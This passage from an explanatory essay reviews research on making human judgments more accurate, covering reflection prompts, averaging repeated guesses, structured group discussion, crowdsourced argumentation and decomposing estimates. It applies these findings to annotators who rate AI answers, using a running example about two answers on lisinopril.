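Telling people to reflect does little, but a less direct method might work better. In 2007, Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the cognitive reflection test in either a normal font or one that was hard to read. Students averaged 1.90 correct answers out of three with the normal font and 2.45 with the hard-to-read one. The researchers proposed that people mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought harder. Several bestselling books repeated the finding.

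Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Among 7,367 people, the average score was 1.43 with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one. Only the original experiment found a significant benefit. One large online experiment supplied about 70% of the participants, but the researchers also found no effect when they weighted all 17 experiments equally.

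The original result came entirely from one question: if five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time. In groups of 20, sixteen students with the difficult font got this right, compared with four with the normal font. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students got it right, so the students with the normal font had probably just done unusually badly.

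In the four experiments that recorded times, people typically took 53 seconds with the hard-to-read font instead of 50. They may have spent some or all of the extra time reading the words.

### Justifications and short training

In *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020) compared several ways of making people reflect. They randomly assigned 1,748 people to different conditions and gave everyone a newer version of the cognitive reflection test that needs less arithmetic. One question is what place you are in if you pass the runner in second place. The correct answer is second, though first is tempting.

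Isler and colleagues told one group to think carefully for at least 20 seconds before each answer, and found no evidence that this improved their scores. Compliance was only 67%, despite a small payment for following instructions, so the experiment may understate the effect of a full 20 seconds. Writing about a time when careful reasoning had led to a good result didn't help either.

Scores did rise when people wrote a sentence justifying each answer, and when they took a short debiasing training that explained three common cognitive biases and had them describe the biases before the test. Both methods gave participants something more specific to do than wait. The training may also have alerted people to trick questions, and they took the test straight afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show that the benefit lasts or carries over to other tasks.

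The wider evidence on asking people to justify their answers is mixed. Isler and colleagues cite some experiments in which justification made people less sensitive to how a choice was worded, and others in which it led to worse decisions, especially when people had a motive to reach a particular conclusion. Debiasing training has also had effects outside reasoning tests: *Reflection predicts and leads to decreased conspiracy belief* (2025) reports that it reduced belief in conspiracy theories. This doesn't quite show a gain in accuracy, since training that made people doubt everything would have the same effect.

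### When extra time helps

A plausible reading of these experiments is that time helps when a person has a rule to apply, a source of facts to consult or a check to run, and does little otherwise. An experiment in Nairobi by Enke and colleagues, which Lawson and colleagues describe, fits this well. People offered about a month's salary for correct answers spent much longer on the problems, but their accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, the cognitive reflection test, it rose from about 35% to 48%. Most people know the arithmetic needed for at least one of that test's questions, so trying harder could help.

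The experiment by Lawson and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that extra time works by letting people apply rules they know. If that idea is right, the instruction to reflect should have helped most when people knew the relevant rule, but its estimated effect was almost exactly the same whether or not they knew it. Perhaps people who knew the rule had already taken the time they needed when working at their own pace. Hurrying seemed to hurt them more than it hurt others, although that difference was not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, people who know the relevant rule should not be rushed, but asking them to take longer than they choose to adds little.

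People may also need a reason to doubt their answers. In two of the font experiments, Meyer and colleagues told people that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. Of 5,325 people, 2,145 then had all three questions right. These people had averaged about 2.46 correct answers before the hint, so many of them had made mistakes they could correct. The other 60% still missed at least one question, even after learning which answers to avoid, so more time alone would probably not have helped them much.

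Having to write a justification may make people doubt their answer, because it is hard to explain why the ball costs 10 cents, the intuitive but wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem. Asking people how they might be wrong is another way to prompt doubt.

None of these experiments gave people a reference work to consult, so they can't confirm the part of the claim about sources of facts. Evans and colleagues' timed fact-checking tasks come closer to that situation. The annotator judging the lisinopril answers would probably benefit more from a drug reference and an instruction to check each safety claim than from an instruction to reflect.

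## Do people answer better after reconsidering, alone or with others?

People with no reason to doubt their first answer tend to keep it, even when they have more time. One remedy is to ask them for a second answer after they have looked for flaws in the first or heard from someone who disagrees. Most experiments on people reconsidering alone use numerical estimates, because researchers can average a person's two answers and measure how far off the average is.

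### What averaging can remove

Suppose $n$ estimates of the same quantity each have error variance $s^2$, meaning the average squared distance from the truth, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The squared error of their mean then contains $n$ terms of size $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ terms of size $rs^2$, all divided by $n^2$:

$$\frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\,r s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

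Averaging more estimates shrinks the second part, $(1-r)/n$, but not the first part, $r$, because $r$ reflects mistakes that the estimates share.

Suppose the typical error $s$ is 10. A person who answers twice draws on much the same knowledge both times, so $r$ might be 0.8, and averaging her two answers reduces the typical error only to about 9.5. For two different people, $r$ might be 0.3, and averaging their answers reduces it to about 8.1. Even if the first person averaged an unlimited number of her own guesses, her typical error would still be about 8.9, so she would do better to average one guess with that of another equally well-informed person. If she has to rely on herself, her second answer needs to draw on different considerations from her first.

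Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, use an example to explain why averaging a person's two guesses can help. If the truth is 100 and the guesses are 110 and 120, their average is off by 15, which is no better than picking one of them at random. If the guesses are 110 and 80, the individual errors are again 10 and 20, but the average is off by only 5. With a first guess of 110, averaging improves on it whenever the second guess falls between 70 and 110, so the second guess can be fairly bad and still help.

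### Guessing twice

In 2008, Vul and Pashler asked people eight questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess to each question. Some people gave it immediately and others three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with psychology students in Leuven, having registered their plan in advance. These are the average squared errors in both experiments:

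| Experiment | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediately | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, after three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediately | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, after three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The average of the two guesses was slightly more accurate than either guess in every row. In the largest group, the typical error fell from about 24 percentage points to about 23. Second guesses were worse than first guesses in every row, so asking people to reconsider and keeping only their latest answer could produce worse data than not asking them to reconsider.

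Vul and Pashler concluded that averaging two guesses helps more when people wait before making the second. The replication by Steegen and colleagues gives this mixed support. The error of an average depends on how much the two guesses' errors overlap, so we can estimate this overlap, $r$, from the table. It is about 0.70 for immediate second guesses and 0.55 for delayed ones in the original, and 0.80 and 0.69 in the replication. So people's guesses did differ more after three weeks, but in the replication the delayed guesses were also considerably less accurate than the first ones, which cancelled most of the advantage. Averaging cut the squared error of the first guess by 8% immediately and by 10% after three weeks, compared with 8% and 18% in the original. The comparison is also imperfect because the replication tested one group in a supervised room and the other over the internet.

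### Assuming the first answer is wrong

Few annotation projects can wait three weeks for a second opinion. Herzog and Hertwig looked for a way to get a usefully different guess straight away. They had 101 students in Basel estimate the dates of 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century, such as the discovery of electricity. About half the students then looked at their first estimates again and followed these instructions:

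1. Assume that your first estimate is wrong.
2. Think of a few reasons why, including which of your assumptions could be mistaken.
3. Decide what those reasons imply. Was the estimate too high or too low?
4. Make a second estimate from this new point of view.

The other students simply estimated again, without seeing their first answers. The researchers then averaged each student's two estimates. For comparison, they also averaged students' first estimates with those of other students:

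| First estimate averaged with | Reduction in error | Estimates on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The same student's repeated estimate | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| The same student's estimate after the four steps | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another student's first estimate | 7.1% | 17.6% |

First estimates were typically about 131 years off, so a 4.1% reduction in error is roughly five years. Of the 50 students who followed the four steps, 36 became more accurate and 12 became less accurate.

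The two groups also had different incentives. Students who followed the steps knew that only the better of their two estimates would count towards a prize, which encouraged them to be bold. Herzog and Hertwig therefore tested another group with the same incentive but no special instructions. That group's error fell by only 0.7%.

Critics later objected to how the experiment measured improvement. Herzog and Hertwig took each student's median gain across the 40 questions. A student who repeats her first answer on more than half of them has a median gain of zero, however much averaging helps on the rest. Students who had only been asked to estimate again were freer to repeat their first answers. When the critics used measures that didn't depend on how often people repeated an answer, the difference between the two groups disappeared.

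Both sides accept that averaging one person's estimates can help. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) list eight publications reporting that it does, going back to 1932. They disagree about whether the four steps add anything. Vul and Pashler got their gains just by asking people for a different guess, so the instruction to look for reasons may matter less than it seems, at least when the estimates will be averaged.

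Research on bias also supports looking for reasons. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments, one on how people weigh new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They prompted some participants to consider the opposite possibility, either by telling them to or by using materials that brought it to mind. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. For example, someone reading a study that supports her view of the death penalty may sincerely believe she is being fair. She can check this by asking whether she would trust the same methods if the results had gone the other way.

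Considering the opposite also helps with anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer report that listing arguments against the suggested number reduced its influence, even among experts in a real-world setting. They argue that an anchor brings to mind mainly facts that fit it, and that looking for counterarguments brings to mind some that don't. A model's answer could similarly anchor an annotator who grades it, although the study didn't test that.

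The annotator comparing the two lisinopril answers could use the same method. Having chosen A, she would assume that B is better and look for reasons. The obvious one is the warning about her patient's kidneys, which she could look up. Averaging a vote for A with a vote for B would only produce a tie, so she would have to give probabilities instead, or check the warning and make a final choice.

### Private answers before and after discussion

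In the Basel experiment, an estimate from another student reduced error by 7.1%, compared with 4.1% for a student's own second estimate, though the difference could be chance. Another person can also explain her answer, but it is hard for people to share what they know without everyone copying whoever speaks first or most confidently.

Two established methods for consulting experts deal with this by controlling the order of events. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, experts answer a questionnaire without meeting. A facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and they revise their answers. This may take several rounds. The IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, usually has one round of discussion and lets the experts talk to each other.

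Both methods follow roughly the same sequence:

1. Each person answers privately, before knowing what anyone else thinks.
2. The group exchanges reasons. Members can point out facts that others missed, or discover that they have read the question differently.
3. Each person privately gives a revised answer. She doesn't have to agree with the group.
4. The organiser combines the revised answers, for instance by averaging them.

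Each person revises their answer privately, so anyone who still disagrees can say so without having to defend their view again. In an ordinary meeting, people would instead negotiate a single answer.

### Four small groups against 1,400 individuals

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tried a similar sequence with an audience of 5,180 people. A speaker on stage read out eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave people 20 seconds to write down each answer. They then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone privately answered all eight again, with 20 seconds for each. The individual answers were all fast judgments, and the group discussions were also short.

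The researchers compared groups' agreed answers with the averages of their members' initial answers, using 280 groups with complete data. The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of all 1,400 initial answers. According to my formula, this is possible only if discussion does more than cancel out random mistakes.

Averaging 1,400 individual answers removes nearly all the random error and leaves mostly the error that people share. With the earlier figures of $s = 10$ and $r = 0.3$, the average would still be off by about 5.5, and adding more people would barely change that. The average of four group answers with a typical error of 8 and a correlation of 0.1 would be off by about 4.6.

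Discussion seemed to reduce shared error. The groups' agreed answers were less biased than the averages of their members' initial answers. Answers moved closer together within each group but further apart between groups, so the groups' remaining errors were more likely to cancel out when averaged.

A second try alone helped little. On the four questions that nobody discussed, averaging the revised answers instead of the initial ones reduced error by less than 3%. The researchers also couldn't reproduce the groups' accuracy with any of seven simple rules, such as taking the median or trusting the most confident member. In a laboratory repeat with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments and reasoning together had contributed most to their agreement. These self-reports are weaker evidence, since people may prefer to think they reasoned.

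Discussion also took less time. Twenty people who each spend 20 seconds answering and a minute talking use about 27 minutes in total per question, while 1,400 people answering alone use nearly eight hours. A fairer comparison is with the same 20 people answering alone, because a crowd of 1,400 is wasteful. Four group answers beat the average of those 20 solo answers too. But one or two group answers were no better than the averages of five or ten initial answers, so discussion helped only when there were several separate groups.

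On the discussed questions, the average of people's privately revised answers was more accurate overall than the average of the answers the groups had agreed on, though this varied by question. This supports ending with private answers instead of a consensus, as Delphi and IDEA do.

Other researchers have since found similar benefits in other settings. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* cites a 2025 follow-up by Navajas's group whose title attributes the benefit to "collective problem decomposition". But discussion may work less well when people care about the answer, because they have more reason to defend a position than when they estimate the height of a tower.

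### Annotators who see an opposing argument

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) adapted the idea to paid annotation. Workers read a sentence and decided whether it showed that a certain person had lived in a certain place. The rules are less obvious than they sound. For example, a country's president counts as having lived there, but someone who merely works in a city doesn't.

In MicroTalk, a worker first assesses a sentence and may then have to justify her answer in writing. If the system has an earlier worker's argument for the opposite answer, it shows her that argument and lets her reconsider. The workers never meet, so nobody has to wait for a partner.

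In one experiment, 51 workers only assessed the sentences and were right 59% of the time. Another 116 also justified their answers and reconsidered them, and they finished at 71%. They were at 66% before reconsidering, so more than half of the gain may have come from writing justifications. The researchers couldn't rule out that less careful workers were more likely to abandon the longer task.

The researchers then asked whether the money would be better spent on more votes. In simulations that gave both methods the same budget, they compared MicroTalk with simply collecting independent answers:

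| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Independent answers, majority vote | 58% |
| Independent answers, weighted by estimated reliability | 64% |
| Full MicroTalk procedure | 84% |

Extra votes didn't help because most workers made the same mistakes. After three or four workers, the majority answer rarely changed. With MicroTalk, a worker in the minority could change other people's minds by giving a good reason. The median worker took 25 minutes to do 20 sentences, compared with 15 minutes for assessment alone.

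The 84% needs some caution because it depends on keeping only workers who wrote relatively complex justifications, a filter the researchers chose after trying others. They also tested just 20 sentences, picked because earlier workers had found them hard. The correct answer for all 20 was that the person had lived there, so anything that made workers more likely to say yes would have raised their scores, even if they reasoned no better.

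### Annotators who argue with each other

An argument written in advance can't be tailored to a worker's particular mistake. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) therefore paired workers who disagreed and had them discuss the question in a live chat. Either worker could end the chat, and both could change their answers. Workers first had to pass a test on the rules, and they practised telling good justifications from bad ones. The rules had short names so workers could cite them easily.

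Live discussion raised workers' accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on the same kind of sentences, including many from MicroTalk. A version of MicroTalk that Chen and colleagues built for comparison raised it by 6.8 points. The groups were small, with 38 places across three batches for discussion and 12 workers for the comparison, but the difference was statistically significant.

Discussion cost much more than having workers read an argument and reconsider. It took an average of 225 seconds of worker time instead of 14, and workers were paid 50 cents instead of 5. Much of the extra cost came from paying workers while they waited for replies. Chen and colleagues suggest that letting people reply at different times would make discussion cheaper.

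Another task was a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers. Workers had to find the one word related to a positive clue but to none of the negative clues. Given the positive clues "suit" and "tie" and the negative clues "corporation" and "speed", the best choice among "business", "card" and "knot" is "card", because a business suit suggests a corporation and a knot is a unit of speed. Accuracy among 12 workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, or from 56 to 83 correct answers out of 84 if every worker answered all seven questions.

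This setup was close to a best case for discussion. Chen and colleagues wrote the questions so that each had one clearly best answer, and a worker who saw it could show her partner why the alternatives failed. Workers also earned more if they held the correct answer at the end of a discussion. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know how many mistakes workers would have corrected by reconsidering alone.

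The transcripts give some idea of why people changed their answers. In the sentence task, the researchers attributed 79% of changes to a persuasive argument and 18% to a worker learning something about the rules. In the word puzzle, 28% came from partners agreeing on what a word or concept meant. In annotation projects, those clarifications may also help with later questions, since a worker who has misunderstood a rule will probably misapply it again.

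Discussion costs much more than a vote, so it makes sense to reserve it for disagreements. Drapeau and colleagues considered waiting until two workers disagreed before asking anyone for a justification, which saves money when most questions are easy. When disagreement is common, it's better to ask the first worker for reasons immediately, so an argument is ready for the next worker who disagrees. Neither approach catches a mistake that everyone makes. If two annotators both prefer the tidy lisinopril answer, they have no disagreement to discuss.

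### Conformity and the case for recording first answers

Averaging and voting work best when people make different mistakes. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière describe the worry that discussion tends to make opinions less diverse and less independent. A confident speaker can lead a group to the wrong answer, and the group's agreement then makes the mistake look well supported.

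MicroTalk provides some evidence for this worry. In an early version, almost as many workers gave up a correct answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. In a later comparison, workers changed their answers 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading one written by the researchers, but about the same share of those changes led to the correct answer. Better writing made the arguments more persuasive but didn't detectably improve workers' judgment about which ones to believe.

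Navajas and colleagues also found that people in the same group gave more similar answers after talking. The answers became more accurate as well, but the increased similarity means the group's agreement deserves less weight. Suppose five people's errors have a correlation of 0.9 after a discussion. By the averaging formula, their mean has an error variance of $0.92s^2$, about what 1.1 independent people with the same individual accuracy would give. Counting them as five independent votes in a dataset would greatly overstate the evidence.

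Recording private answers first doesn't stop people from conforming later, but it preserves a set of independent answers that the organiser can use instead. On questions with known answers, she can also compare responses from before and after discussion to see whether more people moved towards the truth or away from it. Without the first set, she can't tell whether a group reasoned its way to an answer or followed its loudest member.

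It may also help people judge arguments. Drapeau and colleagues tried showing workers the arguments for both sides before they had given any answer, and this made them no more likely to be right. It was only an early trial, and the researchers didn't establish why it failed. One possibility is that workers who have already worked through a sentence are better placed to spot a bad argument about it. (Judges who read a debate between AI systems face a similar problem.)

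Keeping groups separate limits the damage further, because a mistake that one group adopts can't spread to the others. When Navajas and colleagues averaged revised answers from people in different groups, the error was 26% lower on average than when they took the same number of people from complete groups. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 initial answers. An annotation project with 20 people could hold four discussions of five people instead of one large meeting.

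These defences are meant for questions with a correct answer. Schaekermann and co-authors (2018) point out that work like MicroTalk assumes every disagreement can be resolved. Two annotators may fully understand each other's reasons and still disagree about which reply to a grieving person is kinder. Requiring them to agree would mostly favour whoever holds out longest. Recording both answers, with the reasons for each, keeps the disagreement visible to whoever uses the data.

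## When does breaking a judgment into parts help?

Two annotators who both prefer the tidy lisinopril answer have no disagreement to discuss. They might change their minds if someone asked them a narrower question, such as whether each answer mentions the main risks of taking the two drugs together. Narrower questions can draw attention to something people would have skipped, but people can also make an error in answering each one. Numerical estimates are useful for studying when the added attention outweighs the added errors, because researchers can measure the errors exactly.

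### How errors combine

Suppose a person wants to estimate how many car accidents happen in the United States each year. She can guess the number directly, or she can estimate the population, the share of people who drive and the yearly number of accidents per driver, then multiply the three.

It makes sense to measure errors as ratios here, so that an estimate ten times too high counts the same as one ten times too low. Logarithms do this, and they turn the product into a sum:

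$$\log_{10} Q = \log_{10} x_1 + \log_{10} x_2 + \log_{10} x_3$$

The errors in the three logs therefore add up. If they are independent, their variances add up too:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical error of a log, so a $\sigma$ of 1.0 means being off by a factor of ten. With some invented numbers, decomposition can come out ahead or behind:

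| Method | Typical log error | Off by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| Direct guess | 1.0 | 10 |
| Three factors with errors of 0.4 | $\sqrt{3 \times 0.16} = 0.69$ | 5 |
| Three factors with errors of 0.7 | $\sqrt{3 \times 0.49} = 1.21$ | 16 |

In the last row, every factor is easier to estimate than the whole, but the direct guess is still more accurate. With three equally difficult factors, decomposition improves accuracy only if each factor's error is less than $1/\sqrt{3}$ (about 0.58) of the direct guess's error.

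Breaking a judgment into parts helps less when the errors in the parts tend to go in the same direction. If each of $k$ factors has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have a correlation of $r$, the total variance is $k\sigma^2[1 + (k-1)r]$. For three factors with errors of 0.4, a correlation of 0.5 raises the combined error from 0.69, its value with no correlation, to 0.98, which removes nearly all the advantage. This could happen to someone who underestimates every large number.

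Looking up one of the factors reduces the combined error. If the person estimating car accidents finds the population in an almanac, that factor's error falls to almost nothing. The two remaining factors, each with an error of 0.7, give a combined error of 0.99, about the same as the direct guess. Even when a decomposition gives a poor estimate, it can help people see which facts are worth looking up.

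### Postcards, tobacco and car accidents

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 business students questions of varying difficulty. An easy one was how many families lived in the United States. The hardest was how many postcards a radio station received in a contest where Philadelphia high schools competed for a free rock concert by sending in cards with the handwritten words "Carefree Sugarless Gum".

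About half the students answered directly. The others estimated the population of metropolitan Philadelphia, the percentage of people in high school, the percentage of high school students who took part, and the number of cards each participant sent. The researchers then multiplied these estimates. They scored each answer by dividing the larger of the estimate and the truth by the smaller. A perfect answer has an error ratio of 1, and if the truth is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both have a ratio of 5.

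Three groups of students produced 13 comparisons between direct and decomposed estimates. The typical decomposed answer was more accurate in 11, equally accurate in one and very slightly worse in one. The benefit was largest where people knew least. In a group competing for cash prizes, the median error ratio for the number of families was 1.3 with both methods, but decomposition reduced it from 18.0 to 7.4 for pounds of tobacco produced and from 831 to 148 for postcards. Very large errors were also less common with decomposition. Of all direct tobacco estimates, 64% were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones.

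Armstrong and colleagues expected decomposition to help in most situations. Two decades later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, narrowed the claim. They suspected that it helps mainly with extreme quantities, which they defined as numbers of seven or more digits, when people are very unsure of them. They recruited 280 people and gave them either direct or decomposed versions of ten problems. These are the average error ratios:

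| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
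| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition improved estimates of five of the six extreme quantities, and three of the gains were too large to put down to chance. It worsened estimates of three of the four ordinary quantities, but only the result for Argentine immigrants was clearly worse on its own. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that decomposition can improve very bad guesses about huge numbers, but weaker evidence that it harms estimates of ordinary ones.

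The immigrant problem shows how decomposition can do harm. To reach an answer in the thousands, people had to estimate the US population, an extreme quantity that the original question didn't contain. The estimates of each part also varied as widely as the direct estimates of the answer. In that case, the variance formula predicts that combining the parts will increase the error, as it did here. The middle half of the direct answers spanned a factor of 10, compared with nearly 140 for the decomposed answers.

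The gains came partly from correcting people's tendency to guess too low when they estimate very large numbers directly. The formula leaves this out because it treats errors as random. For the area of the United States, the middle half of the direct estimates ran from about 10,000 square miles, roughly the size of Massachusetts, to 2 million, still well below the true area. The middle half of the decomposed estimates ran from about 2.5 million to 5.8 million, a range that included the true area.

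Researchers also make mistakes with very large numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong admit that the published 1975 paper gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. The mistake got past the proofreading, and later papers repeated it. A simple decomposition would have exposed it, since 66.5 billion cards is more than 13,000 per resident in a metropolitan area of about five million.

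Decomposition made people slightly less overconfident, but no more likely to give answers within 10% of the truth. People who guessed directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be that close, and 10.9% were. Those who used decomposition expected 32.6%, and 9.0% were.

In both experiments the researchers chose the parts. Armstrong and colleagues had 11 students break down two problems themselves, and these students gave worse answers than 11 others who received a ready-made breakdown, though the groups were too small to be conclusive. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend a pilot with about 20 people before using a decomposition. If the direct answers vary less than the decomposed ones, it is better to ask the direct question.

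### Scoring the parts before judging the whole

Raters of AI answers seldom multiply anything. They weigh accuracy against completeness or tone, and no formula says how. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, propose a method for this kind of judgment, which they call the mediating assessments protocol. They designed it for business decisions such as whether to buy a competitor. It works like this:

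1. Before evaluating the case, the group chooses a handful of components that matter to the decision, such as the quality of the other company's managers.
2. People score each component on the evidence that bears on it, without letting other components or other people's scores influence them.
3. Once all the scores are visible together, the group discusses the decision as a whole and makes an overall judgment.

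In a takeover, the team that investigates the other company ends each chapter of its report with a rating of how strongly the evidence in that chapter counts for or against the deal, regardless of how important the topic is. Board members then go through the chapters in order and decide, first individually and then together, whether they accept each rating. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole until they have finished, unless they find something that would rule it out, such as accounting fraud.

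The protocol's last step allows for intuition instead of adding up the scores with fixed weights, partly because executives would reject a mechanical rule and partly because the components can interact. For example, a brilliant management team may be worth little if all its members plan to leave after the sale. In an interview carried by the NZ Herald, Kahneman said the purpose was "basically to delay intuition". Of the methods in this field, the protocol is perhaps the clearest attempt to use both kinds of thinking, because people score the components deliberately before making an intuitive judgment that can draw on all the scores.

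The idea goes back to 1956, when Kahneman was in the Israeli Army and noticed that interviewers' general impressions of recruits predicted their later performance poorly. He had interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. A simple average of the scores predicted performance better than the general impressions. The best predictions came from combining this average with an intuitive rating that interviewers made after scoring the traits.

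That is direct evidence for delaying intuition instead of banning it, but it comes from one army's recruits, and Kahneman and colleagues give no figures for the size of the improvement. Structured interviews in general have been studied far more. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarises how well different hiring methods predict job performance. Structured interviews have an average correlation with performance of 0.42, the highest of any method listed, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Squaring these correlations shows that structured interviews account for about 18% of the variation in performance and unstructured interviews for about 4%.

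An influential 1998 summary put the correlations at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers overcorrected for the fact that employers only see the performance of people they hire. The revised figures are lower for both kinds of interview, but the gap between them is wider. Results also vary a lot between workplaces. In about one in ten, the correlation for structured interviews is probably below 0.18, no better than for an average unstructured interview.

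Structured interviews also standardise the questions and the rating scales, so these figures don't isolate the effect of delaying the overall verdict. When Kahneman and colleagues wrote about the protocol, no one had measured its effect on business decisions. Members of a venture capital firm that had adopted a version said it saved time and had led them to better decisions in several cases, but Kahneman and colleagues acknowledged that numerical results would take years.

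### Why the scores need to be independent

The averaging formula from the previous section shows why the protocol requires separate scores. If a first impression influences all six of an interviewer's scores, the errors in those scores might have a correlation of 0.8, and averaging them would reduce the typical error by only about 9%. If she judges each trait on its own evidence and the correlation falls to 0.3, averaging reduces the typical error by about 35%.

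Raters of AI answers seem to do this too, judging by the mismatched answers in Hosking and colleagues' study. Giving the factual check to someone who doesn't rate overall quality should reduce the problem, but it means paying another person to read the answer.

A project can follow the protocol's advice to delay the overall verdict and still record private answers before a discussion. Each annotator can privately score the components, then give an overall rating, and only then talk to anyone else. This order protects her component scores from her own view of the whole, and all her ratings from other people's views. It's unclear how much harm an early verdict does. Lawson and colleagues detected none on reasoning puzzles, but puzzles have demonstrable solutions, and an interviewer's impression of a candidate may be harder to change.

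### Rubrics and what they leave out

A rubric, meaning a list of criteria with instructions for scoring each one, applies the same approach to AI feedback. Suppose a rubric has the annotator score the two lisinopril answers from 1 to 5 for organisation, clarity, tone and safety. Answer A gets 5, 5, 4 and 1, and answer B gets 3, 3, 3 and 5. The rubric makes her look for safety problems, but if the project averages the scores, A still wins by 3.75 to 3.5 because its higher scores on the other three criteria outweigh the missing warning.

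Kahneman and colleagues deal with this by having people evaluate make-or-break components first. For a new technology, for example, people assess whether it works before they assess how much it will cost. A medical rubric could likewise rule out any answer that omits a serious danger, however well organised it is. Letting the annotator make the final choice would also help, provided she saw the safety scores first.

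The list of criteria also shapes that final choice, as it did in Hosking and colleagues' study. A developer wants this influence if the list is right. But if the list leaves out drug interactions, annotators may pay them even less attention than they would without a list, because they assume the developer has thought of everything important.

The timings for marking good and bad passages suggested that scoring parts need not take much longer for an annotator who already reads carefully. A detailed rubric would be more of a burden for someone who planned to skim, because she would have to read the answers properly to fill it in.

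### Splitting AI answers into claims

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides the text being judged, whereas a rubric divides the standards for judging it. In its interface for annotators comparing two long answers, a language model splits each sentence into short claims that each contain one piece of information and keep the original wording as far as possible. For example, a sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films becomes one claim about writing them and another about directing them.

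The interface lists the claims from the two answers side by side. It shows claims that seem less relevant to the user's question in lighter grey, and connects similar claims across the two lists with a line and a keyword. The full answers stay on the screen, and annotators can hide the claims.

With the lisinopril answers, the kidney warning would appear as a claim in B with no line to anything in A, making its omission from A much easier to see. The annotator would still need to look up whether the warning was true. If the model rated the warning's relevance too low, the most important claim on the screen would appear in pale grey.

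Shi and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated annotators. They had a language model score either whole answers or separate claims, then added varying amounts of randomness to its choices. Scoring separate claims helped when the choices were very random. When they were more consistent, splitting alone no longer helped much because the simulation gave trivial claims the same weight as important ones. Filtering out irrelevant claims and accounting for the links gave the best results.

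In the main experiment, 160 people each judged five pairs of answers with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. They picked the answer counted as correct 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, but took an average of 18 seconds longer per comparison with DxHF. That is about one more correct choice in every 21 comparisons, for about six and a half minutes of extra work.

This compares quite well with collecting more votes. If three people used the ordinary display and made independent mistakes, their majority would be correct about 67% of the time, roughly as often as one person using DxHF. But two extra votes would take longer than 18 seconds, since the experiment excluded people who spent under 10 seconds on a response. Annotators' mistakes are also rarely independent, so the real gain from extra votes would be smaller.

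The gain was larger, at 6.4 points, among the 138 participants whom Shi and colleagues classed as less certain. This group excluded only people who gave their certainty the highest possible rating, so it included most participants, many of them probably fairly confident. People also rated their certainty after making their choices, so DxHF may have affected the ratings. The result fits the finding that decomposition helps most when people are unsure, but it would be stronger evidence if the researchers had measured uncertainty beforehand.

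The experiment used only ten pairs of answers. With 160 people, the average for those pairs is fairly precise, but another ten pairs could give a different result. Shi and colleagues also removed questions that needed specialist knowledge, so their results don't show what DxHF would do for a medical comparison. In a follow-up with 36 people, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 65.7% without the links and to 63.0% without the grey shading. These are differences of only one and four correct choices out of 108, too small to show which feature matters.

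### Accuracy against a crowd's votes

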